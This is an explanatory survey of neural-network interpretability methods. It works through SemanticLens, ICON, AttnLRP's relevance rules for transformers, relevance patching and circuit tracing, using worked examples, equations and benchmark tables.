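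The researchers anticipated part of this objection. They write that one must understand how a model uses a concept as well as measure whether it has learned it, so they add relevance scores. For the ox, they used CRP to draw a graph of which groups of neurons in one layer feed groups in the next. The graph showed that a neuron labelled "long fur" depended on a concept of grass in a lower layer, so it probably detects long-haired animals on green fields. The graph is closer to a mechanism than a label is, but it records how much of the score passes between groups and not what operation the neurons perform. The ox experiments also changed the input pictures without switching off any neurons in the graph. The preprint identifies neuron 179 of the same layer as both "long fur" and "Indian person", which may be a misprint but could also mean that one neuron responds to both concepts.

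The researchers tested their labels by generating 40 pictures for each one and comparing a neuron's average response to its own label with its weakest and strongest responses to any label on the list. If the weakest response is 1, the strongest is 5 and the assigned label gives 4, the score is (4 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.75. They compared SemanticLens with CLIP-Dissect, which also uses CLIP, and INVERT, a method from Höhne's lab that needs labelled data. The table gives results for 200 neurons in the last feature layer of each of two networks.

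| Network | Labels to choose from | Random | INVERT | CLIP-Dissect | SemanticLens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50v2 | Objects and their parts (Paco) | 0.13 | 0.28 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| ResNet50v2 | Parts, colours and textures (Broden) | 0.09 | 0.34 | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| ResNet50v2 | ImageNet classes | 0.06 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| VGG-16 | Objects and their parts (Paco) | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
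| VGG-16 | Parts, colours and textures (Broden) | 0.20 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.39 |
| VGG-16 | ImageNet classes | 0.18 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.64 |

SemanticLens's labels are much better than chance, but not consistently better than those of older methods. With each method at its best settings, CLIP-Dissect averaged 0.588 across the study's five networks and SemanticLens averaged 0.542. At a score of about 0.5, a neuron's response to its own label is halfway between its weakest and strongest responses.

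The labels also depend on the foundation model. Replacing one version of CLIP with another lowered the average SemanticLens score for the same neurons from 0.542 to 0.491. The researchers acknowledge that a foundation model that is biased or has too little training in the subject will distort the analysis. A foundation model that associated oxen with carts could hide the fault that an audit was meant to find. The researchers recommend choosing a specialised model, as they did for skin lesions, but admit that some subjects have none.

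The Berlin researchers' claims about the method vary in strength. The preprint's abstract says SemanticLens operates "without human input", while Fraunhofer HHI's project page, *SemanticLens*, says "minimal human input". The second is more accurate, since people wrote the lists of valid concepts and inspected the neurons that matched nothing. The preprint also says the method helps "bridge the 'trust gap'" between AI and engineered systems, whereas the journal version's abstract says only that it helps reduce the opacity that limits confidence in AI.

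SemanticLens is mechanistic in the broad technical sense but mostly not in the narrow, causal sense, because its main results are descriptions, and in the one experiment that deleted neurons the fault largely remained. The title therefore gives the change-of-label account some support. The account doesn't fit the method, which is new and combines the group's own CRP with CLIP and neuron labelling, a technique that other researchers had developed since 2017.

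### Testing many concepts at once

Some of the same researchers have since worked on a form of auditing that does not label neurons. *ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) measures how much of the variation in a layer's activations each concept explains after accounting for the other concepts. Its co-authors include Dreyer, Samek and Frederik Pahde, also of Fraunhofer HHI, but the first and last authors work in Tübingen and at the Charité.

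Rane and colleagues criticize the common practice of testing one concept at a time, for example by training a probe to read a patient's sex from a layer. The probe might succeed only because sex correlates with something else that the model uses. They also complain that such methods largely re-derived ideas about variable importance without consulting the statisticians who had studied it for decades. Casper had made much the same criticism of mechanistic interpretability researchers.

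ICON first looks for the combination of concepts and the combination of activations that vary together most strongly. It subtracts that pattern and repeats the search until a new pattern adds less than 1%. It then divides the variation that each pattern explains among the original concepts, starting with the one that has the largest weight. As a simplified example, suppose separate tests find that a scanner setting explains 40% of a layer's variation and sex explains 30%, but together they explain only 42% because they are correlated. ICON gives the scanner setting 40% and sex the remaining 2%, and reports 58% as unexplained. Rane and colleagues acknowledge that there is no unique way to divide the shared part, and they chose this one to reduce false alarms.

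They tested ICON on simulated images where they knew the right answer. On an error scale from 0 (exact) to 1 (completely wrong), ICON scored 0.34 and 0.22 in the last two internal layers, against 0.52 and 0.39 for the best of seven other methods. At the output, a standard regression measure was slightly better, at 0.14 against ICON's 0.15.

Their skin-cancer experiment again used VGG-16 and the ISIC images. They trained ten networks, pasting the outline of a microscope lens into between 0% and 90% of the melanoma pictures. As that share increased, ICON's score for the lens at the output rose from about 0% to 43% of the total for all concepts and diagnoses. Both a clean network and one trained with the lens in 40% of the melanoma pictures encoded it in their early layers, but only the second carried it through to the output. When the researchers audited the clean network on data where the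 lens and melanoma usually appeared together, ICON still gave the lens less than 1% in the last two layers. A probe gave it up to 12%, although the network's training images did not contain the lens.

They also audited a network trained to identify binge drinkers from brain scans, which was 60.0% accurate, against 50% for guessing. ICON attributed the network's output mainly to the person's sex. After retraining on data in which sex and drinking were unrelated, accuracy fell to 53.3%. The drop supports ICON's attribution, although the balanced sample was also smaller, which could have lowered accuracy too.

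A second network predicted people's age from brain scans. Age explained about 77% of the variation in its output, the 30 other concepts explained very little, and about 22% remained unexplained. A probe ranked employment status highest after age, but employment had no significant link to the prediction in a separate statistical test that controlled for age and the other leading concepts. ICON measures the size of the unexplained part without identifying what is in it, whereas SemanticLens lists neurons that match no label so that a person can inspect them.

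ICON therefore makes it easier to tell concepts that a model merely encodes from those that influence its output, but it does not identify the neurons involved. It also assumes that layers encode concepts linearly, and it can't discover concepts that aren't on the list. Rane and colleagues describe it as observational and recommend confirming its findings with targeted tests. They have not yet changed activations along the directions ICON finds, and they leave open when its results can be interpreted causally.

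## AttnLRP and the explanation of large language models

The CRP experiments used convolutional networks, whose layers mostly add up weighted inputs, so LRP's basic rule suits them. Transformers are harder for LRP because attention multiplies activations by one another, and normalisation divides each activation by a number that depends on all of them. LRP was of little use to mechanistic interpretability researchers until it had rules for these operations.

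*XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake et al., 2022) proposed LRP rules for attention heads and layer normalization. The team came from Tel Aviv University and TU Berlin and included Eberle, Montavon and Müller. The HHI team behind CRP then published a fuller set of rules in *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi et al., 2024), which aimed to score every neuron in a large language model, including those inside the attention heads.

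### Where gradients miscount

For a single neuron without a bias, gradient × input gives the same shares as LRP, but it overcounts when a network multiplies two activations. Suppose the activations are 2 and 3, so the output is 6. A small increase in the 2 raises the output by three times as much, so its gradient is 3 and its score is 2 × 3 = 6. The 3 has a gradient of 2, so its score is also 6. The scores add up to 12, twice the output.

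LRP's basic rule has the same error if it uses each factor as the other's weight. Achtibat and colleagues proved that the total relevance then doubles at every such multiplication. They correct this by giving each factor half the relevance, so the 2 and the 3 each get 3 and the total is 6 again.

AttnLRP justifies splitting a product's relevance equally between its two factors with Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint payoff. If both factors start at zero, the product stays at zero until both are present, so whichever factor arrives last adds the whole product. Each arrives last in half of the possible orders, so each gets half. The sizes of the factors don't affect the split, so the rule would divide 0.1 × 60 into 3 and 3.

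Normalisation causes the opposite error. Transformers rescale each token's activations many times. A simplified version of this step divides a list of numbers by its length, so (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8). For the first output, 0.6, gradient × input gives the 3 a score of 0.384 and the 4 a score of −0.384. These scores add up to 0 because doubling both inputs would leave the output at 0.6, so the inputs together seem to have no effect.

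Holding the 5 fixed solves this, because the operation becomes a multiplication by 0.2. The 3 gets 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 and the 4 gets nothing, so the total matches the output.

Ali and colleagues worked out how much relevance real normalisation layers lose. These layers add a tiny constant, ε, to the variance of the activations before dividing, and the share of relevance that survives is

$$1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}[x]}{\varepsilon + \mathrm{Var}[x]}$$

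With a variance of 1 and an ε of one millionth, only about a millionth gets through. The effect also appeared in trained models. In a transformer that recognised handwritten digits, the sum of the gradient × input scores tended to fall as the model's output rose. With the new rules, the sum followed the output closely.

### Rules for attention

An attention head computes how much information to move from each token to the current one. It multiplies the current token's query vector by each token's key vector, which gives one score per token. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The head then multiplies each token's value vector, which holds the information to move, by its weight and adds up the results.

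Suppose two tokens have scores of 1.10 and 0. Softmax turns these into weights of 0.75 and 0.25. If their values are the single numbers 8 and 4, the head outputs 0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × 4 = 7.

Ali and colleagues treat the weights 0.75 and 0.25 as constants, which makes the head an ordinary linear layer. If the output has a relevance of 7, the first value gets 6 and the second gets 1. The scores, queries and keys get no relevance. This shows which information the head moved but not why it attended to those tokens. An induction head uses its queries and keys to search for an earlier "A", so this rule leaves out the search that makes the head interesting.

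AttnLRP sends relevance through the weights too. The two sets of rules compare as follows:

| Operation | Ali and colleagues | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|
| Linear layer | Basic LRP rule | Basic rule with a tiny constant in the denominator |
| Activation function | Ordinary gradient | All relevance passes to the single input |
| Normalisation | Divisor held constant | Divisor held constant |
| Attention weight × value | All relevance to the value | Half to the weight, half to the value |
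| Softmax | No relevance passes | A linear approximation, with the remainder left in a constant |

In symbols, AttnLRP's rules for an attention weight $A_{ji}$ and a score $x_i$ are

$$R(A_{ji}) = \sum_p \frac{A_{ji}V_{ip}}{2\,O_{jp}+\varepsilon}\,R(O_{jp}), \qquad R(x_i) = x_i\Big(R(s_i) - s_i\sum_k R(s_k)\Big)$$

where $V_{ip}$ is entry $p$ of token $i$'s value vector, $O_{jp}$ is the matching entry of the head's output for token $j$, and $s_i$ is the weight that softmax produces from $x_i$. The 2 in the denominator makes the equal split.

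In the example, the first value and its weight now get a relevance of 3 each, and the second value and its weight get 0.5 each. The softmax rule then gives the first score 1.10 × (3 − 0.75 × 3.5) ≈ 0.41 and the second score 0. Each score is a product of a query and a key, so its relevance splits equally between them.

These shares add up to about 3.9 of the original 7, and the remaining 3.1 stays in the softmax. Achtibat and colleagues defend this by noting that softmax has a non-zero output even when all its inputs are zero. Two scores of 0 would give weights of 0.5 each, much as a neuron with a bias produces an output without any input. They treat the leftover relevance as the share of a hidden bias, and LRP has always let biases keep some relevance. Arras and colleagues say more bluntly that the rule doesn't conserve relevance.

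Strict conservation would be worse here. Earlier researchers had divided the hidden bias's share equally among the scores, and in the example this would give some relevance to the second score, which is 0. The next backward step divides by that score plus a tiny constant, so the result becomes enormous. When Achtibat and colleagues tried this on Llama 2 7B, a language model from Meta, relevance values ranged from about −10<sup>15</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup>, and the heatmap looked like random noise. With AttnLRP, the values stayed between −4 and 4.

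Vision transformers, unlike language models, needed one more change because their gradients are noisy. Achtibat and colleagues replaced the basic rule in most linear layers with the γ-rule, which gives extra weight to contributions that have the same sign as the neuron's output. γ has to be tuned for each model.

Both sets of rules take little code. Ali and colleagues treated the attention weights and divisors as constants when computing gradients, then ran gradient × input. Arras and colleagues extended this approach to AttnLRP. When activations are multiplied together, they let gradients flow through half of the product and treat the other half as a constant. The network in the example still computes 3 + 3 = 6, but the gradient for the 2 falls from 3 to 1.5, so gradient × input gives 2 × 1.5 = 3, as the equal split requires. This version ran 1.8 to 2 times as fast as the HHI team's original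 software on a small BERT model, and about 1.5 to 1.6 times as fast on Llama 3.2 1B. Because it works through gradients, it is also easy to use in attribution patching.

### Testing heatmaps by deleting words

Achtibat and colleagues tested AttnLRP much as Chormai and colleagues had tested their heatmaps, by deleting inputs from most to least relevant. They also deleted inputs in the reverse order, which should hardly affect the model's score for its answer at first. In both runs they replaced the deleted inputs with zeros and averaged the score over all the steps. They measured faithfulness as the difference between the two averages.

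For the vision transformer ViT-B-16, the average score was 7.67 when the least relevant pixels went first and 1.48 when the most relevant went first. AttnLRP's faithfulness was the difference, 6.19. A random order gave 4.71 both ways, so its faithfulness was about zero.

They ran this test on 3,200 ImageNet pictures and, for Llama 2 7B, on 4,000 samples each from IMDB film reviews and Wikipedia articles. For Mixtral 8x7B and Flan-T5 XL, they used SQuAD v2, a set of questions about short passages, and checked how often the most relevant token was part of the correct answer in the passage.

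| Method | ViT, ImageNet | Llama 2, IMDB | Llama 2, Wikipedia | Mixtral, SQuAD | Flan-T5, SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.01 | −0.01 | −0.07 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Gradient × input | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.54 | 1.23 | 4.05 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| Gradient-weighted attention rollout | 2.60 | 1.61 | 9.79 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| AtMan | 0.70 | −0.20 | 3.31 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
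| Ali and colleagues' rule | 2.53 | 1.72 | 7.85 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 2.50 | 10.93 | 0.96 | 0.94 |

Integrated gradients averages the gradient over a series of inputs between a blank one and the real one. Attention rollout multiplies the attention weights of successive layers. AtMan suppresses attention to one token at a time.

AttnLRP had the best or tied-best score in every column, but the table overstates its advantage. On vision, most of the gain came from the γ-rule. When Achtibat and colleagues added that rule to Ali's method, it scored 6.06, almost the same as AttnLRP. On Mixtral, AtMan was better at outlining the whole answer, with an 83% overlap between its highlighted tokens and the answer, against 72% for AttnLRP. That comparison assumes that a model relies only on the answer, which Achtibat and colleagues admit is not quite true.

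AttnLRP improved most over the older rule on Mixtral, raising the share of correct top tokens from 50% to 96%. When asked what country Normandy is in, Mixtral output "France". The older rule highlighted "Normandy" most strongly, while AttnLRP highlighted "France".

Despite the method's name, attention accounted for less than half of this improvement. Applying AttnLRP's rules to attention alone raised the figure from 50% to 70%. Mixtral's MLPs also multiply activations together, and using the equal split there raised the figure to 78%. The remaining increase, to 96%, came from the layers that choose which of several MLPs process each token. Ali and colleagues had not discussed either kind of layer, so the HHI team had to decide how to extend the older rule to them. Flan-T5 has neither kind, and the older rule did almost as well as AttnLRP on it.

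Ali and colleagues' tests suggest that normalisation matters more than attention in simpler models. They started with a blank sentence, added words in order of relevance, and measured how quickly the model's confidence in the right answer rose. On short film reviews, plain gradient × input scored 0.847. Holding the attention weights constant raised this to 0.855, holding the normalisation divisor constant raised it to 0.907, and doing both gave 0.908.

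A known weakness of deletion tests is that a text with half its words blanked out is unlike anything the model saw in training, so the model's score may fall partly because the input is strange. Comparing two deletion orders reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The tests also check the relevance scores of input tokens, and good scores for tokens don't guarantee good scores for hidden neurons.

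AttnLRP needs far less computation than methods that delete tokens one at a time. For a text of 4,096 tokens, those methods need 4,096 forward passes, whereas AttnLRP needs two forward passes and one backward pass in its memory-saving mode. Even in that mode, it uses far more memory than they do. On a machine with four 40-gigabyte graphics processors, AttnLRP ran out of memory on longer texts with the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, while the deletion methods could handle full-length texts.

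### Different rules for different models

Arras and colleagues, also at HHI, tested the methods on a task where grammar determines the right answer. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the verb is plural because of "keys", not "cabinet". They collected about 29,000 such cases from real text and used each method to explain the difference between the model's scores for the singular and plural verbs. A good heatmap should highlight the subject.

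They compared both sets of LRP rules with ALTI-Logit, a method developed elsewhere that follows the residual stream to divide the output score among the tokens. ALTI-Logit holds the attention weights constant and doesn't trace anything back through the MLPs. The table shows how often the subject was among the two most relevant tokens.

| Model | ALTI-Logit | Ali and colleagues' rule | AttnLRP | Gradient | Random |
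|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base | – | 69% | 78% | 78% | 8% |
| BERT large | – | 56% | 64% | 56% | 8% |
| GPT-2 Small | 87% | 74% | 71% | 59% | 28% |
| GPT-2 XL | 89% | 82% | 78% | 58% | 28% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 69% | 69% | 88% | 28% | 24% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 61% | 75% | 89% | 28% | 24% |

AttnLRP was clearly best on Llama 3.2, but on GPT-2 it came third, behind a method that AttnLRP's developers had said it improved on. Arras and colleagues could not explain the difference, since the two models share most of their components. Two other measures gave broadly the same ranking. A fourth, which used only the sign of each token's relevance, put all three of these methods below chance, and the researchers concluded that it was unsuitable.

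The result matters for mechanistic interpretability because researchers have traced many circuits in GPT-2, and the rule that works best on newer models may not be the best one for rechecking them.

In *Revisiting LRP* (2025), Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues at Tel Aviv University pointed out that all these rules leave out the relevance of a token's position. The team included Lior Wolf, who had co-written the 2022 paper. Attention by itself ignores word order, so transformers add information about each token's position. Some older models add a position vector to each token's vector at the start. Suppose one entry of the token vector is 3 and the matching entry of the position vector is 1, so the model works with 4. If the 4 has a relevance of 8, the token should get 6 and the position 2. A heatmap that counts only the token's share loses the other 2.

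Llama and many other recent models instead rotate each query and key in every layer by an angle that depends on the token's position. AttnLRP assigns no relevance to this rotation. Bakish and colleagues assign it half of the relevance of each rotated query and key, keep a separate total for each layer, and add the positive parts to the token's ordinary score.

On a version of Llama 2 7B trained to classify film reviews, this raised the score for adding words in order of relevance from 0.779 to 0.796. On Llama 3 8B predicting the next word of Wikipedia articles, the score rose only from 0.559 to 0.562. In image models, the new heatmaps covered whole objects better, but AttnLRP still outperformed them in half of the tests that removed the most relevant patches first.

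Positional scores alone worked almost as well as AttnLRP, which surprised Bakish and colleagues. This may be weaker evidence about the role of position than it seems, because a rotation inherits its relevance from the query or key it acts on. A word that matters for its meaning will therefore also get a high positional score. Their final heatmap also discards negative values, so it can't show evidence against an answer.

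By 2026, AttnLRP had become the usual starting point for transformers. Bakish and colleagues built on it and used it as their main baseline. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) applied its gradient form to forecasting models because it was fast and simple. For a Llama-style model, the best-supported choice is therefore the basic rule with a small stabilising constant for linear layers, the equal split for products, a fixed divisor for normalisation and the linear approximation for softmax. On GPT-2, the older rule has done better. Vision models also need the γ-rule, and skipping the softmax makes their explanations only slightly worse. The positional rules help where word order or image layout matters.

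However, the choice is not settled. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) compares LRP scores with the effect of removing inputs one at a time. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) tries to avoid separate rules for each kind of model by running LRP on the record of operations that software keeps for computing gradients.

### Finding and changing neurons in a language model

Achtibat and colleagues also used AttnLRP to study individual neurons in Phi-1.5, a small language model from Microsoft. The model completed "The ice bear lives in the" with "Arctic". AttnLRP gave every MLP neuron a relevance score, and neuron 3948 in layer 17 stood out.

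To find what activates this neuron, the researchers collected the Wikipedia sentences that activated it most strongly and ran AttnLRP backwards from the neuron, which highlighted references to cold weather. To find which words the neuron makes more likely, they multiplied its output weights by the vector for each word in the vocabulary. "Freezing" and "Arctic" ranked high, and "skiing" and "Rudolph" also appeared. WeightLens later used a similar comparison with the vocabulary for transcoder features.

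The researchers then switched off neuron 3948 and strongly amplified neuron 5687 in layer 18, a neuron they had found using a sentence about children and sugar. With these changes, the model generated text placing ice bears in the "sweet, sugary treats of the candy store". Amplifying a third neuron, associated with dryness and sand, produced "desert".

These are interventions on a model's internals, the kind of test that mechanistic researchers ask for, but the evidence is limited to a few examples. The candy result also came from changing two neurons at once. Strongly amplifying a candy neuron might produce candy whatever the sentence was about, so the result doesn't show how much the model had relied on neuron 3948. The researchers also didn't report how often such changes work across many sentences.

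The neuron study borrowed most of its tools from language researchers, who had already looked for "knowledge neurons" and projected neurons' weights onto the vocabulary. The paper's bibliography includes none of the circuits papers from OpenAI or Anthropic. In early 2024, the HHI team was studying the same kind of object as mechanistic researchers, with similar interventions, but apparently without drawing on their work. This fits a convergence of two lines of research better than a change of label. The paper also presents AttnLRP as an extension of LRP and doesn't call it "mechanistic".

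The documentation for the team's software library, LXT, now suggests using the scores to label sparse autoencoder features as well as neurons, and to steer what a model writes.

### Attention heads that read and heads that remember

By 2025 the HHI team was using AttnLRP to study what individual attention heads do, a standard question in mechanistic interpretability. In *The Atlas of In-Context Learning*, Kahardipraja, Achtibat and colleagues (2025) studied how models answer a question when the prompt includes a document that may contain the answer. If the document says that the boxer Mike Tyson worked as a firefighter, the model can answer "firefighter" from the document or "boxer" from what it learned in training.

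The researchers wanted to find the heads responsible for each. They didn't rely on attention weights, because heads often pay a lot of attention to the first token for no useful reason. They instead ran AttnLRP from the model's answer and added up the positive relevance of each head's output. They did this for questions with a false document, keeping cases where the model followed the document, and for questions without a document, keeping cases where the model remembered the right answer. Each head's score is the difference between its average relevance in the two settings:

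$$D_h = \mathbb{E}_{\text{document}}\big[R_h(y_{\text{false}})\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{no document}}\big[R_h(y_{\text{true}})\big]$$

The 100 heads with the highest scores are "in-context heads", and the 100 with the lowest are "parametric heads", which draw on what the model learned in training. Together they make up roughly a quarter of the heads in each of the three models, versions of Llama 3.1, Mistral and Gemma 2 with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

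Kahardipraja and colleagues tested the heads by switching them off. In Llama 3.1, removing 20 heads of the relevant kind reduced recall, a measure of how much of the correct answer appears in the reply, by 14% to 64%, depending on the dataset and setting. Removing 100 reduced it by 44% to 69%. Removing random heads made little difference. The researchers had identified the heads using one set of questions, NQ-Swap, but removing them also reduced performance on another, TriviaQA.

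They also compared their method with one that finds heads by their attention weights. Removing 20 of the in-context heads did about as much damage as removing 100 heads chosen by the other method. This is the clearest evidence in the paper that LRP gives circuit researchers something they could not get from attention alone. They did not compare AttnLRP with plain gradients in this experiment.

Kahardipraja and colleagues report in their conference slides that removing parametric heads had little or no effect when a document was available, but removing in-context heads also hurt answers from memory. This is probably because some in-context heads read the question, which the model needs to do in either case. The researchers split the in-context heads by how much of their relevance went to the question and how much to the answer in the document. "Task heads" read the question and matter most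 in the middle layers, while "retrieval heads" copy the answer and matter most in later layers.

They tested these roles with a second kind of intervention, using biographies of 4,255 people. They compressed the outputs of task heads and parametric heads into function vectors, single vectors that make a model perform a particular task when inserted into a run. For retrieval heads, they changed the attention weights so that the heads copied from a different place. Both changes steered the model's answers as intended. The researchers could also use retrieval heads to tell whether an answer came from the document and, if so, from which words, though they call this last result preliminary.

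Scoring attention heads with LRP began outside Berlin, years before 2025. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) adapted LRP to a machine-translation transformer to decide which heads mattered, and found that most of the others could be removed. The atlas cites that study and Anthropic's work on induction heads, and it takes function vectors from other researchers. So by this point the HHI team was combining its own way of finding components with other people's ways of testing them.

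In February 2025, Arras and colleagues pointed to recent work that used gradients in place of activation patching, and suggested that methods such as LRP "might perform even better". Work on relevance patching tested that suggestion later the same year.

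## Relevance patching, circuits and sparse features

Activation patching tests one component at a time, so testing a whole model takes an extra run for each component. Circuit researchers needed a way to estimate the results for all the components at once with less compute, which led them to the same calculation as the Berlin group. In August 2025, six months after Arras's team suggested that LRP might give better estimates than gradients, Jafari and colleagues published relevance patching (RelP).

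### From gradients to relevance

Attribution patching, Nanda's fast estimate, runs the model on both inputs and then makes one backward pass from the output of the original run. It multiplies the change in each component's activation by the gradient:

$$\hat{c}_{\text{AtP}}(n) = (a'_n - a_n)^\top \frac{\partial L}{\partial a_n}$$

Here $a_n$ is the activation of component $n$ on the original input, $a'_n$ is its activation on the other input, and $L$ is a number that summarises the model's answer, such as the difference between its scores for two words. Researchers average the result over many pairs of inputs. A single backward pass gives the gradient for every component, so the computation needed hardly grows with the number of components.

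RelP keeps this formula and replaces the gradient with a coefficient from LRP:

$$\hat{c}_{\text{RelP}}(n) = (a'_n - a_n)^\top \rho_n, \qquad R_n = a_n\,\rho_n$$

The coefficient $\rho_n$ is relevance per unit of activation, which Chormai's team had already used to find relevant directions. In the small network whose output is 2A − B, neuron A has an activation of 3 and a relevance of 6, so its coefficient is 2. If A's activation on the second input is 1, RelP predicts a change of (1 − 3) × 2 = −4, which exactly matches the output's fall from 4 to 0. If the patch sets A to 0 instead, the prediction is −6, which is A's relevance with the sign reversed. With a baseline of zero, RelP is therefore ordinary LRP applied to hidden neurons.

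The gradient for A is also 2, because nothing non-linear lies between A and the output. The two methods differ when the signal passes through an activation function. GPT-2 uses GELU, which multiplies its input by a number between 0 and 1 that grows with the input. For an input of −1 the multiplier is 0.159, so the output is −0.159. The curve slopes slightly downwards there, so the gradient is −0.083. LRP holds the multiplier fixed and uses 0.159 in place of the gradient. The table shows what each method predicts when a patch changes the input from −1 to another value.

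| New input | True change in output | Gradient estimate | LRP estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.9 | −0.007 | −0.008 | +0.016 |
| 0 | +0.159 | −0.083 | +0.159 |
| 1 | +1.000 | −0.167 | +0.317 |

The gradient is accurate for the tiny change and has the wrong sign for the larger ones. The LRP coefficient has the wrong sign for the tiny change, is exact when the input goes to zero, and at least has the right sign for the largest change. LRP suits patching because replacing one input with another can change activations a lot, but it is not a better approximation in general.

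Jafari and colleagues list rules for each part of a transformer, including the attention rule from Ali's team, which holds the attention weights constant. In their experiments, however, they used ordinary gradients for attention instead of that rule. For GPT-2 and Pythia, a family of open models for research, they only held constant the divisor in normalisation and the multiplier in the activation function. For Qwen2 and Gemma 2, whose MLPs multiply activations together, they also split the relevance equally between the two factors. They credit none of these rules to AttnLRP. The normalisation rule came from Ali's team, the activation rule from an earlier TU Berlin paper on a different kind of language model, and the equal split partly from a 2019 chapter by Arras and others on recurrent networks.

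### The indirect-object test

The main test uses a task called indirect object identification. Given "Then, Mary and John went to the shop. Mary gave a drink to", a model should continue with "John". Jafari and colleagues built 100 pairs of such prompts from templates and measured the difference between the model's scores for the two names. The two names swap roles within each pair, so the right answer changes from "John" to "Mary".

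They patched three kinds of activation in eight models: the residual stream, the attention outputs and the MLP outputs. They then compared the true effects with the estimates from attribution patching (AtP) and RelP. The table gives the correlations, where 1 means a perfect positive linear relation and 0 means no linear relation.

| Model | MLP, AtP | MLP, RelP | Attention, AtP | Attention, RelP | Residual stream, AtP | Residual stream, RelP |
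|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.195 | 0.992 | 0.979 | 0.962 | 0.753 | 0.968 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.551 | 0.993 | 0.961 | 0.982 | 0.671 | 0.884 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.006 | 0.956 | 0.461 | 0.965 | 0.740 | 0.853 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.507 | 0.967 | 0.981 | 0.986 | 0.728 | 0.898 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.501 | 0.948 | 0.879 | 0.903 | 0.695 | 0.874 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.717 | 0.981 | 0.933 | 0.965 | 0.684 | 0.922 |
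| Qwen2-7B | 0.471 | 0.622 | 0.395 | 0.569 | 0.230 | 0.549 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.910 | 0.952 | 0.942 | 0.956 | 0.391 | 0.769 |

RelP did better than attribution patching in 23 of the 24 comparisons. On the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, attribution patching was no better than noise, while RelP came close to the true effects. The improvement was usually small for attention outputs, and the one exception, where attribution patching was slightly better, was the attention outputs of GPT-2 Small. One would expect the least gain for attention outputs, since the experiments used no special rule for attention.

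Nanda had already explained some of these failures of attribution patching. Its linear estimate is inaccurate in the residual stream because the activations there are large and the normalisation that follows is far from linear. It is also inaccurate at the first MLP in GPT-2 Small because that layer works as an extension of the word embeddings. RelP treats the normalisation divisor as a constant, so its advantage in the residual stream fits his explanation. Jafari and colleagues did not test RelP's rules one at a time, so each rule's contribution is unknown.

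RelP's results are weakest on Qwen2-7B, the largest of the eight models and the one where a fast estimate would be most useful, with correlations of only 0.55 to 0.62. The test covers only one task, which has a one-word answer. Correlation also ignores scale, so estimates that were always double the true value would still score 1. RelP also needs a second input for comparison, which researchers may not have for a longer piece of writing.

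### Sparse feature circuits in Pythia

Jafari and colleagues then used RelP on sparse features. Samuel Marks and colleagues had trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia-70M and traced circuits of features for subject-verb agreement, such as choosing "have" instead of "has" after "The secretaries near the cars". To estimate each feature's effect, they applied integrated gradients to its activation. With ten steps, integrated gradients takes ten times as many passes as a single gradient.

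The researchers scored each circuit by keeping its parts and setting everything else in the model to its average activation. With $L(C)$ for the circuit's result, $L(M)$ for the full model's and $L(\varnothing)$ for the result when every part is at its average, the measure is

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{L(C) - L(\varnothing)}{L(M) - L(\varnothing)}$$

If the preference for the right verb is 0.5 in the full model, 0 in the averaged model and 0.4 in the circuit, the faithfulness is 0.8. Completeness applies the same formula to everything outside the circuit, so it is close to 0 for a good circuit.

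The researchers found the circuits with 300 sentences and tested them on 100 others. RelP's circuits were about as faithful as those from integrated gradients and took a fraction of the computation to find. They were more faithful than integrated gradients' circuits when the circuits consisted of neurons, and when the researchers removed the error terms of the autoencoders for attention and MLPs. These terms hold whatever an autoencoder fails to reconstruct. Removing the error terms for the residual stream severely damaged the model's performance, so even the best circuits depended on parts that nobody could interpret.

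About 100 features accounted for most of the behaviour, while about 1,500 neurons were needed to explain half of it. This looked like strong evidence that sparse features are a better unit for circuits than neurons.

The Berlin group had already applied LRP to circuits before RelP. In June 2025, a team at HHI led by Sayed Mohammad Vakilzadeh Hatefi, and including Samek and Lapuschkin, published a paper on LRP-guided pruning, which deletes parts of a network according to their relevance. Deleting the parts that matter little overall makes a model smaller, while deleting those that matter little for one task leaves a circuit for that task. Jafari and colleagues cite this work as showing that LRP can support both uses. The two Berlin teams took up circuits within two months of each other, one by extending the group's older work on pruning and the other by adopting the patching framework.

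### Anthropic's attribution graphs

Anthropic had meanwhile built its own way of tracing circuits. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, March 2025) draws an attribution graph for each prompt. The nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the possible outputs and the reconstruction errors, and each edge shows how much one node contributes directly to another.

The features come from a cross-layer transcoder, which reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the output of every later MLP. When it replaced all the MLPs in an 18-layer research model, the model still predicted the same next token in about half of the test cases. To study a particular prompt, the researchers add the missing difference back as error nodes, so the activations and outputs match the original exactly. They also hold the attention weights and the normalisation divisors at their values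 for that prompt. This makes the connections between features linear, and the weight of an edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\,w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of the earlier feature and $w_{s \to t}$ sums every linear path between the two. This has the same form as the CircuitLens formula. Ameisen and colleagues point out that the edges into a feature add up to its total input. In LRP's terms, each step conserves relevance.

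The table compares how each team handles the non-linear parts of a transformer. It includes Arora and colleagues, who applied RelP to individual neurons.

| Part of the model | Jafari and colleagues | Arora and colleagues | Ameisen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | Divisor fixed | Divisor fixed | Divisor fixed |
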